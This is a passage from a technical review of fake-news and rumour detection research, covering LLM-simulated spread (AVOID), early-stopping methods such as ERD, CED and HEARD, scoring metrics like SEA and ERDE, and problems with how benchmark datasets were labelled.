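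4. The story starts with a few randomly chosen agents, whose connections come from a real social network, and spreads to their neighbours up to a fixed depth. Each agent has a memory of recent posts and a longer-term summary of older ones.
5. One network turns the story's text into numbers and a graph network does the same for the simulated cascade. AVOID combines the two and gives a verdict.

In one simulation, an agent with the persona of a strong Trump supporter sees a claim about a suspicious spike in votes at 3am. Its memory contains the view that the Russia investigation was a witch hunt. The agent decides that the new claim fits this view and shares it immediately.

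AVOID combines the text's numbers, $\mu_c$, and the cascade's numbers, $\mu_g$, with a gate $a$ between 0 and 1:

$$o = a\,\mu_c + (1-a)\,\mu_g$$

With $a = 0.8$, for example, the text has four times the weight of the simulation. Training also penalises differences between the two representations. Gu and colleagues justify this by assuming that each representation consists of a shared meaning plus its own random noise, so the penalty removes only noise. But that assumption also treats anything in the cascade that is missing from the text as noise. The penalty therefore makes the simulation less likely to add the kind of independent evidence that makes real replies useful.

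### How large the improvement is

In the same test as the truncated cascades, AVOID classified 90.8% of PolitiFact stories and 89.3% of GossipCop stories correctly without seeing any real spread. BERT got 78.4% and 80.4%. The best competing content-based detectors were L-Defense, with 88.0% on PolitiFact, and BREAK, a network that links the sentences of an article, with 87.8% on GossipCop. AVOID's scores stay the same at 10% and 30% because it does not use real reactions as they arrive.

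This version of PolitiFact has 489 stories, and Gu and colleagues set aside 20% of them for testing, or about 98. The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 90.8% on 98 stories is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.908 \times 0.092}{98}} \approx 0.057$$

The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%. AVOID's lead over L-Defense is fewer than three stories and could easily be luck. Its lead over BERT is about 12 stories, which is harder to explain by chance. On GossipCop, which has about 1,137 test stories and a margin of error of 1.8 points, AVOID leads BREAK by 1.5 points.

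AVOID also came first on three larger datasets that have no record of the spread.

| Accuracy | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test stories (approximate) | 148 | 2,070 | 941 |
| BERT | 80.1% | 82.8% | 86.3% |
| GenFEND | 89.9% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| Best rival | 92.6% | 86.4% | 91.8% |
| AVOID | 96.0% | 88.2% | 93.6% |

AVOID's lead over the best rival is about 5 stories on PolitiFact, 37 on GossipCop and 17 on Weibo. None of these leads is conclusive alone, but a system with no advantage would be unlikely to come first on all three datasets. The most similar system is GenFEND, which has a language model play different readers and write separate comments but doesn't simulate any spread between them. AVOID beats it by 2.6 to 6.1 points.

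Gu and colleagues also removed parts of AVOID one at a time. Accuracy fell substantially without the penalty that aligns text and cascade, clearly without the verifiers, consistently without the personas, and slightly without the images. Removing the filter, so that every story went through the simulator, raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points. It also more than tripled the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), which determines the model's cost.

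### Where the extra information could come from

Nobody has reacted to the story yet, so a simulated cascade contains no new observation of it. Let $Y$ be the label, $X$ the story's text and images, $M$ everything the simulator brings with it (the language model, the personas and the checking tools) and $G$ the simulated cascade. Apart from random choices, $G$ depends only on $X$ and $M$, so

$$P(Y \mid X, M, G) = P(Y \mid X, M)$$

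The simulation adds no information beyond the story and what the model and its tools already contain. It can help only by extracting information from $M$ that the small text network lacks.

Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's analyses were more helpful than its verdicts, and imagined readers may still be another good way to extract a model's knowledge. Testing this would require asking DeepSeek-V3 about the same stories directly and combining its answer with the text in the same way. Gu and colleagues report no such test, and they don't state which language model the rival systems used.

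Removing the filter more than tripled the token count, so probably about a third of stories go to the simulator. The rest keep BERT's classification, so all of the improvement on the larger PolitiFact dataset, from 80.1% to 96.0%, must come from that third. If the filter's BERT performs like the one in the table, it was wrong on about half of those stories, while AVOID was wrong on at most 12%. Part of the improvement comes from AVOID's better text network, which scored 85.7% on its own. The simulated readers' opinions seem unlikely to account for the rest unless the language model generating them can itself identify false stories fairly well.

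It may well have. PolitiFact and GossipCop are older than DeepSeek-V3, so the model may have read the fact-checks in training.

The verifiers can also consult external sources or fact-checking tools, but Gu and colleagues do not name the tools or limit them to information available when the story appeared. A web search today for an old PolitiFact story could return the article that supplied its label. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy without verifiers as a sign that credible users help to contain rumours, but accuracy would also drop if the verifiers had been looking up the answers.

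Verifiers also revise their methods whenever a judgement conflicts with the true label. Gu and colleagues state that the personas were built only from training stories and without labels, but they don't say the same about these corrections. A test on stories newer than the language model, with a search tool that returns only pages from before each story appeared, would settle most of these questions.

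### Simulated and real reactions

Gu and colleagues offer another kind of support, a comparison between AVOID's cascades and real ones.

| Average per cascade | PolitiFact, real | PolitiFact, simulated | GossipCop, real | GossipCop, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 4.20 | 4.45 | 3.09 | 3.22 |
| Structural virality | 2.81 | 2.93 | 2.30 | 2.19 |
| Verifiers | 4.88 | 5.00 | 2.29 | 2.00 |
| Positive comments | 54.6% | 57.8% | 75.8% | 73.2% |
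| Negative comments | 36.1% | 31.5% | 5.8% | 3.7% |

The averages are close, partly because the researchers set the number of verifiers and the maximum cascade depth in advance. The close match in the tone of comments is more impressive, because the agents produced the comments themselves.

However, a detector needs the simulation to be accurate for each individual story. If two real cascades have depths of 2 and 6, a simulator that predicts 6 and 2 matches their average depth but is wrong about each cascade.

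In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) found that language models have this weakness. They collected 9,947 comments on 2020 COVID-19 news from 207 Reddit communities and had two versions of Google's Gemini write comments on the same articles. Telling the models which community they were writing for made their overall picture of the communities more accurate, but helped much less with individual articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched a community's attitude (positive, negative or neutral) 63% of the time without being told the community and 62% when told. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 59% to 63%. Wen and colleagues didn't study fake news or personas like AVOID's, but their results show why similar averages are weak evidence that a simulator can predict how people will react to one new story.

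One of AVOID's own examples is a PolitiFact story that alleged an Obama-led coup, secret tunnel meetings and a plot to reduce the population. The story spread widely in reality, but in the simulation only a handful of agents took part. Gu and colleagues attribute the small cascade to the story's implausibility and to DeepSeek-V3's safety training, which discourages spreading such material. The result could still help detection, since AVOID learns from simulated cascades and may come to associate small ones with fakes. But it is the opposite of the pattern on Twitter, where Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories spread further than true ones.

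Simulated comments can also be too relevant and too in character to be realistic. *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains via LLM-Based Domain-Aware User Modeling* (2026) describes another detector with simulated users. A language model rated 500 of its comments and 500 real ones on whether they suited the user's profile and were relevant to the news. The generated comments scored higher overall and varied less. Real people wander off the subject and act out of character, so a simulator whose comments score higher than theirs is not reproducing them very closely.

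### Whether anyone can fake the spread

A common argument for using real reactions is that a liar controls the wording of a story but not how strangers respond to it. In *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this claim on detectors that link users to all the posts they have shared, so that the verdict on a post depends partly on what else its sharers have shared. In simulations on two real datasets, coordinated groups of accounts changed these detectors' verdicts. Accounts with a record of sharing real news can make a fake story look more credible to the detector.

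Wang and colleagues consider the tree of a single story harder to manipulate. An attacker would need many accounts to share the same post, and simple checks for unusual activity would probably detect them. This supports the original argument for large cascades, but the support is weaker in the first minutes, when a detector has only a few reactions and each one counts for more. Replies may also be a weak point, as *CogniDir* notes that researchers have done little work on how malicious comments affect detectors that rely on replies.

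AVOID is partly protected here because it ignores real reactions and nobody can plant accounts among its simulated readers. It is still vulnerable to anyone who rewrites the story or publishes pages for the verifiers' search tools to find. Gu and colleagues leave simulating malicious users to future work.

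## Deciding when to give a verdict

Most detectors described so far give their verdict at a point researchers picked in advance, such as the fortieth repost or the eighth hour. A few choose the point separately for each story. Choosing when to decide is a different problem from telling fake stories from true ones, and it is hard to score, because a program can do well on one measure researchers designed for it without using the evidence.

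### Checkpoints and decision points

Researchers usually test early detection by cutting off every story at a series of checkpoints and measuring accuracy at each. *RumorGuard* (2026), for example, gives each detector the source post and whatever comments appeared before the checkpoint. All the detectors did relatively poorly with only the source post and improved as comments arrived, although on the Twitter16 dataset several older ones got slightly worse after 12 hours.

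A test like this measures how accurate a detector is after six hours, but it doesn't determine when a platform should act on a particular story. For example, a fake story might have 60 posts, with the detector updating its estimate after every ten.

| Posts seen | Time since first post | Estimated probability of "fake" | Verdict | Flips so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 minutes | 0.30 | True | 0 |
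| 20 | 40 minutes | 0.80 | Fake | 1 |
| 30 | 2 hours | 0.70 | Fake | 1 |
| 40 | 5 hours | 0.45 | True | 2 |
| 50 | 12 hours | 0.90 | Fake | 3 |
| 60 | 30 hours | 0.98 | Fake | 3 |

The verdicts at 1, 6 and 24 hours would be "fake", "true" and "fake". Someone who sees "fake" after an hour can't tell whether that verdict will last without waiting for the next checkpoint. Zeng and Gao point out that this wait also delays the decision.

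Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, a survey of the general problem, describe the trade-off as a sum of two costs. If a system gives the verdict $\hat{y}$ at time $t$ and the right answer is $y$, its cost is

$$C_m(\hat{y}\,|\,y) + C_d(t)$$

where $C_m$ is the cost of an error and $C_d$ is the cost of the delay. Suppose a detector is wrong about 30% of stories at the first post, 20% after an hour, 15% after six hours and 12% after a day. If an error costs 1 and each hour of delay costs 0.01, the average costs are 0.30, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.36, so the best time is one hour or six. If an hour costs only 0.001, the averages are 0.30, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.14, and it is better to wait a day.

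Some stories are clear at once and others stay doubtful for days, so using the same waiting time for all of them is wasteful. But a system has to decide whether to wait before it sees the next posts. Mathematicians call this problem *optimal stopping*, and the statistician Abraham Wald solved a simple version in the 1940s. His test tracks a ratio that measures how much better one explanation fits the observations than the other, and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit. The limits depend on the error rates that the user will accept. The classic test assumes that the observations are independent, but replies on social media are not, because people read and copy one another.

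### ERD: learning to stop from rewards

Zhou, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *Early Rumour Detection*, used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Their system, ERD, works through a story in four steps:

1. It collects posts in small batches, five at a time on Weibo and two at a time on Twitter. If a batch takes more than an hour to fill, ERD processes it anyway.
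2. A GRU updates its summary of the story.
3. A second, smaller network reads the summary and estimates the future reward from stopping and from continuing. ERD takes the action with the higher estimate.
4. When ERD stops, a classifier turns the current summary into a verdict.

During training, the reward at each step is

$$r = \begin{cases} \log M & \text{if it stops and is right} \\ -P & \text{if it stops and is wrong} \\ -\varepsilon & \text{if it continues} \end{cases}$$

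Here $M$ is the number of correct verdicts so far, $P$ is a large penalty and $\varepsilon$ is a small one. The value of continuing also includes the highest reward expected from later steps, reduced by 5% for each step of delay. Zhou and colleagues train the classifier and the stopping network alternately, holding one fixed while they train the other.

ERD reached an accuracy of 93.3% on Weibo after an average of 7.5 hours, and 85.8% on Twitter after 3.4 hours. The same classifier scored 95.7% and 87.3% when given every post, so stopping early lowered accuracy by about two points. In one example, a Weibo post claimed that hairy crabs contained harmful hormones. ERD flagged it after 34 minutes, while the official rebuttal took more than 24 hours.

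When Zeng and Gao ran the same code on PHEME, the Twitter collection that Zhou and colleagues had used, ERD read 97.6% of the posts before stopping, and its accuracy was 78.4%. In the original experiment, it had needed about four posts per story, out of an average of 17.

Zeng and Gao blame the rewards. Suppose, for example, that the reward is 1 for a correct stop, −10 for a wrong one and −0.01 for each wait. After 40 minutes, the detector in the invented example is 80% sure that the story is fake. If that estimate is right, stopping has an expected reward of $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1.2$. Waiting for all four remaining batches would reduce the reward by only 0.04, so ERD would wait. Stopping wouldn't have a positive expected reward until the detector was about 91% sure.

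Zhou and colleagues say only that $P$ is large and $\varepsilon$ is small, so it's hard to tell whether different settings caused the discrepancy. Zeng and Gao also grouped the posts differently. Whatever the cause, ERD's speed seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up, so the original 3.4 hours is a poor guide to how fast it would be elsewhere.

### CED: stopping at a confidence threshold

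Song, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *CED*, used a simpler rule. Their system, whose name stands for credible early detection, reads reposts in groups of ten and estimates the probability $p_i$ that the story is a rumour after each group. For a threshold $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1, it then does one of three things:

- If $p_i \geq \alpha$, it stops and answers "rumour".
- If $p_i < 1 - \alpha$, it stops and answers "not a rumour".
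- Otherwise, it waits for the next group.

In the invented example, the detector reaches the right verdict after 40 minutes with a threshold of 0.75, after 12 hours with 0.875 and after 30 hours with 0.975. With a threshold of 0.65, it would stop after ten minutes with the wrong verdict, because its score at that point, 0.30, is below the lower cutoff of 0.35 (1 − 0.65).

CED is trained to classify stories, but its training also rewards an early stopping point and penalises probabilities that drift back across the threshold afterwards. When Song and colleagues removed the reward for stopping early, CED used 21.1% of the reposts instead of 17.9%, with almost the same accuracy. Removing the penalty for drifting back lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%.

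On Weibo, CED-CNN, a version of CED that adds convolutional networks to read the original post and the reposts, reached 94.1% accuracy after reading only 13.2% of the reposts, with a confidence threshold of 0.875. On Twitter, raising the threshold from 0.875 to 0.975 increased the share of reposts read from 32.1% to 43.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.1% to 70.4%.

The Twitter result also shows that CED-CNN was right less than 97.5% of the time when its predicted probability reached 0.975. Since it read 43.8% of the reposts on average, at most 43.8% of stories can have run to the end without crossing the threshold. If it had guessed at random on all of those and been right 97.5% of the time on the rest, it would have made about 23 errors per 100 stories, but it made almost 30. Zeng and Gao object more generally that a network's predicted probability doesn't reliably reflect how confident one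 should be.

*Calibration* adjusts a network's probabilities to match how often it is right. *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control* (Ringel, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calibrates the stopping rule itself. The user chooses how much accuracy to give up compared with reading everything, and the method sets thresholds that keep the loss of accuracy within that limit. The average loss can stay within the limit even when many of the earliest verdicts are wrong, so the method also controls the loss among stories that stop by a given time. The guarantee requires new stories to resemble the ones used for calibration, which is hard to ensure with breaking news.

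A simple threshold may still be hard to beat. Renault and colleagues tested stopping rules on 77 datasets of measurements such as heart signals and sensor readings, using the same calibrated classifier for each rule. The simple threshold was among the best four when all errors carried the same penalty and the penalty for delay rose steadily. It dropped out of the top group when the penalty for missing an anomaly was 100 times that for a false alarm and the penalty for delay rose exponentially. None of the datasets came from social media, and the comparison left out systems that learn the classifier and the stopping rule together. Even so, researchers who propose a more elaborate rule for rumours ought to show that it can beat a calibrated threshold.

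### HEARD: predicting whether the verdict will flip

CED stops when its current estimate is extreme enough. HEARD, which Zeng and Gao introduced in 2022, instead tries to predict whether later posts will change the verdict. A recurrent network gives a verdict after each batch of posts, and HEARD counts the times the verdict has flipped by time $t$, written $I(t)$. In the invented example, the count is 1 after 40 minutes and 3 after 12 hours.

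To predict future flips, HEARD uses a *Hawkes process*, a model of events that can trigger more events, as an earthquake triggers aftershocks. Its central quantity is the *intensity* $\lambda(t)$, the expected number of events per unit of time at time $t$. In the standard version, each event raises the intensity for a while and the effect then fades. Zeng and Gao considered this too rigid for flips, which depend on what people happen to post next. They therefore used a *neural Hawkes process*, in which a network learns how the intensity changes:

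$$\lambda(t) = f\big(\tilde{W}\,\tilde{h}(t)\big), \qquad f(x) = \beta \log\big(1 + e^{x/\beta}\big)$$

The list of numbers $\tilde{h}(t)$ summarises the past flips and their timing, and it keeps changing between posts as time passes. The weights $\tilde{W}$ come from training, and $f$ makes sure that the intensity is positive, with $\beta$ setting its scale. Adding up the intensity from the current time $t_i$ onwards gives the expected number of flips still to come:

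$$\Delta \hat{I}(t_i, \infty) = \int_{t_i}^{\infty} \lambda(t)\, dt$$

HEARD stops and gives its current verdict at the earliest $t_i$ for which this number is zero, meaning that it predicts no more flips. Since $\lambda(t)$ is always positive, the integral can't be exactly zero, so a working program has to round it.

Suppose that after 40 minutes the predicted intensity is $0.8e^{-0.5s}$ flips per hour, where $s$ is the number of hours from now. Its integral over all future time is $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ flips, so HEARD continues. If the predicted intensity after 12 hours is $0.1e^{-0.5s}$, the integral is 0.2, which rounds to zero, so HEARD stops and outputs "fake".

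HEARD's training penalises wrong verdicts, late stopping and bad predictions of when the verdict will next change. But a stable verdict can still be wrong. Zeng and Gao note that some rumours look settled for a long time before an authoritative source refutes them, and that the correction may get little attention on social media. Because HEARD uses only the posts, it could stop with the wrong verdict before the correction appears.

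### An imitation agent with a language model

A large language model can read replies well without much training, but running it again after every new post takes a lot of computation. In *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent*, Zeng, Shao and colleagues (2026) use a small neural network, the agent, to decide when to stop waiting for more posts. The language model then runs once, on the posts seen so far.

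The agent learns from examples of good and bad stopping points. To make them, Zeng and colleagues run the language model after every post in 50 labelled stories and compare its verdicts with the labels. They then apply three rules, which they call experts:

- The *conservative expert* stops once the verdict is right and stays right.
- The *early-action expert* stops the first time the verdict is right, even if it flips later.
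- The *misleading expert* covers stories on which the final verdict is wrong, and stops once the verdict is wrong and stays wrong.

In the invented example, the early-action expert would stop after 40 minutes and the conservative expert after 12 hours. If the story had been true, the misleading expert would have stopped after 12 hours.

The agent practises on 100 unlabelled stories while another network tries to tell its choices from the experts' choices. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, training minimises

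$$0.7\,D(\pi, \pi_c) + 0.15\,D(\pi, \pi_e) - 0.15\,D(\pi, \pi_m)$$

where $D$ measures how much the agent's behaviour $\pi$ differs from that of the conservative, early-action and misleading experts. The minus sign pushes the agent away from the misleading expert. This avoids having to choose rewards by hand, which went wrong with ERD, although someone still has to choose the three weights. Giving the conservative expert less weight generally led to earlier stops and lower scores.

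The table compares the methods when each has only 50 labelled stories to learn from. It gives macro F1, with the share of posts used in brackets. GPT-4o mini is a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| | PHEME | Twitter | BEARD | Twitter-COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, first post only | 0.604 | 0.535 | 0.445 | 0.578 |
| CED | 0.453 (98%) | 0.654 (62%) | 0.543 (55%) | 0.524 (42%) |
| HEARD | 0.501 (27%) | 0.627 (65%) | 0.553 (34%) | 0.530 (18%) |
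| Agent with GPT-4o mini | 0.646 (21%) | 0.702 (53%) | 0.546 (55%) | 0.586 (37%) |

The agent did clearly better than CED and HEARD on PHEME. On BEARD, the one dataset designed for early detection, it did no better than HEARD and used more posts. On the COVID-19 stories, it did barely better than GPT-4o mini given only the first post.

The agent's timing also varied widely between training runs. On the Twitter dataset, the share of posts it used had a standard deviation of 0.40 over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it must have stopped near the beginning in some runs and near the end in others. Someone who trained the agent only once would have little idea whether it stopped early or late.

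The results in the table are for very little training data. When trained on several hundred labelled stories, HEARD had an F1 of 0.788 on BEARD in Zeng and Gao's experiments, far above any F1 in the table.

### Three scores for one story

*Early Rate*, which Song and colleagues introduced, is the average share of a story's posts that a system uses before it stops. If there are $N$ stories, and the system stops at post $i_s$ of the $n_s$ posts in story $s$, then

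$$ER = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \frac{i_s}{n_s}$$

Lower is better. Like every measure based on the share of a cascade, it only works on finished stories.

*Accuracy over time* sets a series of checkpoints but lets the system stop before them. If the system has already stopped by a checkpoint, its verdict stands; otherwise, it must give its current verdict. Zeng and Gao report the accuracy and the average time of the decisions.

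*Stabilized Early Accuracy* (SEA), also from Zeng and Gao, combines correctness, earliness and stability. For one story that the system reads in $m$ batches, stopping at batch $k$,

$$SEA = \frac{1}{3}\left[c + \left(1 - \frac{i}{n}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{F}{m-k}\right)\right]$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $F$ is the number of flips that would have followed if the system had kept going. The score for a dataset is the average over its stories.

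The next table applies all three to the invented story, for a system that stops at a threshold of 0.75 and one that stops at 0.875.

| | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.875 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision point | 20 posts, 40 minutes | 50 posts, 12 hours |
| Early Rate | 20/60 = 0.33 | 50/60 = 0.83 |
| Correct at the 30-minute checkpoint | No | No |
| Correct at the 6-hour checkpoint | Yes | No |
| Correct at the 24-hour checkpoint | Yes | Yes |
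| Flips after the decision | 2 in 4 batches | 0 in 1 batch |
| SEA | (1 + 0.67 + 0.50)/3 = 0.72 | (1 + 0.17 + 1)/3 = 0.72 |

Both verdicts are right and one comes more than 11 hours sooner, but they get the same SEA score. The later flips cancel out the benefit of the early verdict, even though no one would have seen those flips if the system had stopped at that verdict.

### HEARD's results on BEARD

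Zeng and Gao tested the methods on BEARD, which they built by searching Twitter for the earliest posts about claims that Snopes covered. The stability column is calculated from the other scores. The last row is explained below.

| | Accuracy | Early Rate | Stability | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first post only | 56.5% | 0.091 | 0.80 | 0.758 |
| ERD | 70.9% | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.570 |
| CED | 76.9% | 0.674 | 0.97 | 0.689 |
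| HEARD | 78.9% | 0.490 | 1.00 | 0.765 |
| Always "not a rumour" | 55.7% | 0.091 | 1.00 | 0.822 |

HEARD was more accurate than CED and used 49% of the posts instead of 67%, so it ranks higher without the need for a combined score. ERD used nearly all of the posts. HEARD's lead in accuracy over CED is only about five stories in a test set of roughly 240, although Zeng and Gao averaged the results over five random splits.

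Using 49% of the posts may not be very early, since the average BEARD story has about 2,750 posts and lasts about 65 days. The 49% figure is also an average that gives a story with ten posts as much weight as one with 10,000, so it doesn't show how many hours or posts HEARD typically needed. PHEME stories are much shorter, and there HEARD took a little under six hours on average with a 48-hour deadline. Zeng and Gao warn that even this result may overstate how early HEARD was, because the dataset may be missing the real beginning of each rumour.

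The last row is the present author's calculation, and Zeng and Gao ran no such test. It imagines a program that answers "not a rumour" at the first post of every story, whatever the post says. BEARD has 667 non-rumours among its 1,198 stories, so the program would be right 55.7% of the time. Its Early Rate would be 0.091, the same as for BERT, which also used only the first post. Its verdict would never flip, so its stability would be perfect:

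$$SEA = \frac{0.557 + (1 - 0.091) + 1}{3} \approx 0.82$$

This assumes that the test sets have the same proportion of rumours as the whole dataset. The program would beat HEARD's 0.765 without catching any rumours. The same calculation gives about 0.82 on the Twitter dataset, where HEARD scored 0.789, and 0.83 on PHEME, where HEARD scored 0.841.

Earliness and stability make up two-thirds of the SEA score, and a program can easily achieve both while ignoring the posts. A program that answered at the first post and never changed its verdict would score 0.64 on BEARD even if it got every story wrong. ERD got 71% of its verdicts right and scored 0.570.

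Zeng and Gao also report F1, and the constant answer would have a macro F1 of only about 0.36 on BEARD, compared with HEARD's 0.788. SEA's weakness therefore doesn't undermine their finding that HEARD beats CED and ERD, but a high SEA alone is very weak evidence that a detector works.

### What a better score would weigh

Renault and colleagues argue for scoring each system by its average penalty for errors and delay, with the size of each penalty stated openly. SEA also penalizes delay, but nobody set its penalty with a platform's needs in mind. Under SEA, answering at the first post instead of halfway through the story counts about as much as being right on an extra 40% of stories.

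Researchers who look for early signs of depression or gambling problems in people's posts have faced the same difficulty. Many of them use the early risk detection error (ERDE), which *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) sets out in full. Applied to rumours, it charges $c_{fp}$ for a false alarm, $c_{fn}$ for a missed rumour and nothing for correctly leaving a true story alone. A correct alarm after $k$ posts costs

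$$c_{tp}\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,k-o}}\right)$$

where $o$ is a deadline. With $c_{tp} = 1$ and a deadline of 50 posts, an alarm at post 45 costs almost nothing, one at post 50 costs 0.5 and one at post 55 costs nearly as much as a miss. Delay therefore counts only for rumours, which makes sense because nobody needs a quick decision to do nothing. *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (2025) uses ERDE to design the training objective as well as to test the result.

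A program that always answered "not a rumour" would have an ERDE of 0.44 on BEARD if the penalty for a miss were 1, since 44% of the stories are rumours. But a program that flags everything can get a low ERDE if the penalty for a false alarm is small. In the depression study, that penalty was 0.129, the share of people in the test set who were depressed. With the same penalty, a program that flagged every BEARD story at the first post would have an error of only 0.07. If the penalty for a false alarm were the same as for a miss, the error would be 0.56. The right penalty depends on what a platform does with flagged stories, since sending a true story for human review does less harm than deleting it.

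*Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) suggests that a false alarm based on very little evidence could be worse than a later one in an ambiguous case, but ERDE penalizes both equally.

Another option is to multiply accuracy by speed instead of adding them. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) uses *latency-weighted F1*, which multiplies F1 by a speed factor based on the correct alarms. A detector that catches nothing has an F1 of 0, so it scores 0 regardless of speed. One that flags everything immediately would still score about 0.61 on BEARD, because rumours are common in that dataset.

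The harm from a delay in detecting fake news depends on how many people see the story before anyone acts, which counting posts or hours only approximates. A six-hour delay matters far more if a million people see the story in that time than if ten do. Platforms have these numbers, but outside researchers rarely do.

Stability deserves less weight than SEA gives it, and perhaps none if the system can't revise a verdict. SEA even scores a wrong verdict higher if it never changes than if it would have been corrected in the next batch. If a platform allows revisions, the score should count the harm associated with each one, such as people seeing a warning on a true story before the platform removed it.

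No single number suits every platform, so plotting accuracy against earliness for a range of settings is more informative. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) does this for alerts about failing conversations and AI agents. It also plots the share of failures caught, because a system can appear faster by raising the alarm only in easy cases. Renault and colleagues added two programs to their comparison, one that always answers at once and one that always waits until the end. These two beat most published methods at seven of the ten cost settings. For rumours, the plot should also include a program that answers "not a rumour" to everything at the first post.

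## The datasets and where their labels come from

The scores in the previous sections compare a detector's predictions with labels that people gave the stories, often about a decade ago. New detectors are still tested on the same few datasets. For example, the experiments in *RumorGuard*, from November 2026, use Weibo, Twitter15, Twitter16, PolitiFact and the somewhat newer Weibo21.

### Seven datasets

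Weibo, Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME are the four most popular rumour benchmarks, according to *It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023). *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) introduced PolitiFact and GossipCop as a pair, and Zeng and Gao built BEARD for early detection. The dates for Twitter16 in the table come from *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024).

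| Dataset | Stories | Period | Who decided what was false or a rumour | Where the other stories came from | How researchers found the posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 2,313 rumours, 2,351 non-rumours | Published 2016 | Weibo's rumour service | Chinese news media | Source posts with their reposts and replies |
| Twitter15 | 1,490 tweets, about 370 for each of four labels | Published 2017 | Fact-checking sites such as Snopes | Verified media accounts and older datasets | Keyword search, keeping influential tweets |
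| Twitter16 | 818 tweets, about 205 for each of four labels | March 2015 to December 2016 | As for Twitter15 | As for Twitter15 | As for Twitter15 |
| PHEME | 1,972 rumours, 3,830 non-rumours | August 2014 to March 2015 | Journalists on the research team | Other popular tweets about the same five events | Live collection, starting after each event began |
| PolitiFact | 432 fake, 624 true | Published 2018 | PolitiFact's journalists | Stories that PolitiFact rated true | Search for the headline |
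| GossipCop | 5,323 fake, 16,817 true | Published 2018 | The website GossipCop | The website E! Online | Search for the headline |
| BEARD | 531 rumours, 667 non-rumours | March 2015 to January 2021 | Snopes | Snopes's news section | Repeated searches back in time |

### What a label records

Researchers score a detector against labels they call the *ground truth*. A story can get a "false" label only if someone chose to check it, so the true stories often have to come from another source.

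The GossipCop website scored celebrity stories from 0 (fake) to 10 (real), and almost 90% of them scored below 5 because its main purpose was to expose fakes. Shu and colleagues used those low-scoring stories as the fake ones in the GossipCop dataset. For the true ones, they took articles from a single outlet, E! Online, and counted everything it published as true. A program can therefore do well on GossipCop by recognising E! Online's style or choice of subjects. This helps explain why the publisher's name accounted for 97% of the measured feature importance in Cao and colleagues' tests on this dataset.

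The amount of discussion can also reveal the label. The averages below are calculated from totals reported by Shu and colleagues and by Zeng and Gao. "Twitter events" is an older set of 992 events that many papers call "Twitter". The FakeNewsNet figures include only tweets that share the story.

| Average posts per story | Fake or rumour | True or non-rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter events | 366 | 944 |
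| PHEME | 16 | 19 |
| BEARD | 4,981 | 986 |
| PolitiFact | 382 | 640 |
| GossipCop | 98 | 52 |

Fakes have more posts than real stories in BEARD and GossipCop, but fewer in PolitiFact and the Twitter events. A detector that learned to treat heavy discussion as a sign of a fake would therefore be more accurate on the first two and less accurate on the others. The topics and the search methods probably explain much of the difference between datasets.

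Mu and colleagues found no overlap in time between the rumours and the non-rumours in either Twitter16 or Weibo, so a program given only the date of each post could in principle get every label right. If the dates were hidden, a program could still infer something about them, because stories from different months mention different people and events. Account ages also contain some information about when a story spread, since an account created in 2016 can't have shared a story in 2015.

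### When "rumour" doesn't mean "false"

PHEME's rumour labels mark information that was unverified when someone posted it, whether or not it later proved false. This definition comes from *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and Procter, 2016). Journalists followed the events as they happened but labelled the tweets afterwards, once the facts were clear. According to *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, they saw only tweets with many retweets, at least 100 for the largest events. They marked each tweet as a rumour or not, grouped the rumours into stories, and separately recorded whether each story proved true, proved false or stayed unverified.

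Later users of PHEME have often treated its rumours as fake news. *Lifelong Evolution* (2025) lists them under the heading "Fake". But *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (2026) selected the PHEME rumours that had a known outcome and at least 15 replies, and 414 of those 563 were true. A detector trained to call them all fake would learn the wrong label for nearly three-quarters of them.

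Twitter15 has a similar problem. Its four labels are non-rumour, false rumour, true rumour and unverified rumour. The published results of the path classifier describe true rumours as posts debunking a fake, but the largest event in that group is the death of the actor Paul Walker, which really happened. Mu and colleagues kept only two groups and report 372 "rumours" and 370 "non-rumours", which match the numbers of true and false rumours, respectively, in the original data. One of their sample "rumours" is a tweet about the driver who died with Walker. They seem to have swapped the two names. This doesn't change how accurately a program separates the groups, but a real system that used these labels would flag the true stories.

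In BEARD, a story is labelled a rumour if it appeared under "Fact Checks" on Snopes and a non-rumour if it appeared under "News". A claim that Snopes checked and confirmed would therefore still count as a rumour.

Even a careful verdict may not fit the text that a detector reads. Thibault and colleagues give an example from the LIAR-New dataset. PolitiFact rated a statement false because it accompanied a fake video, but the dataset contains only the statement, which is true on its own. They also had two experts examine 100 LIAR-New cases in which GPT-4's verdict disagreed with the label. The experts agreed that GPT-4's reasoning was valid in 55 of them.

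### Missing first posts

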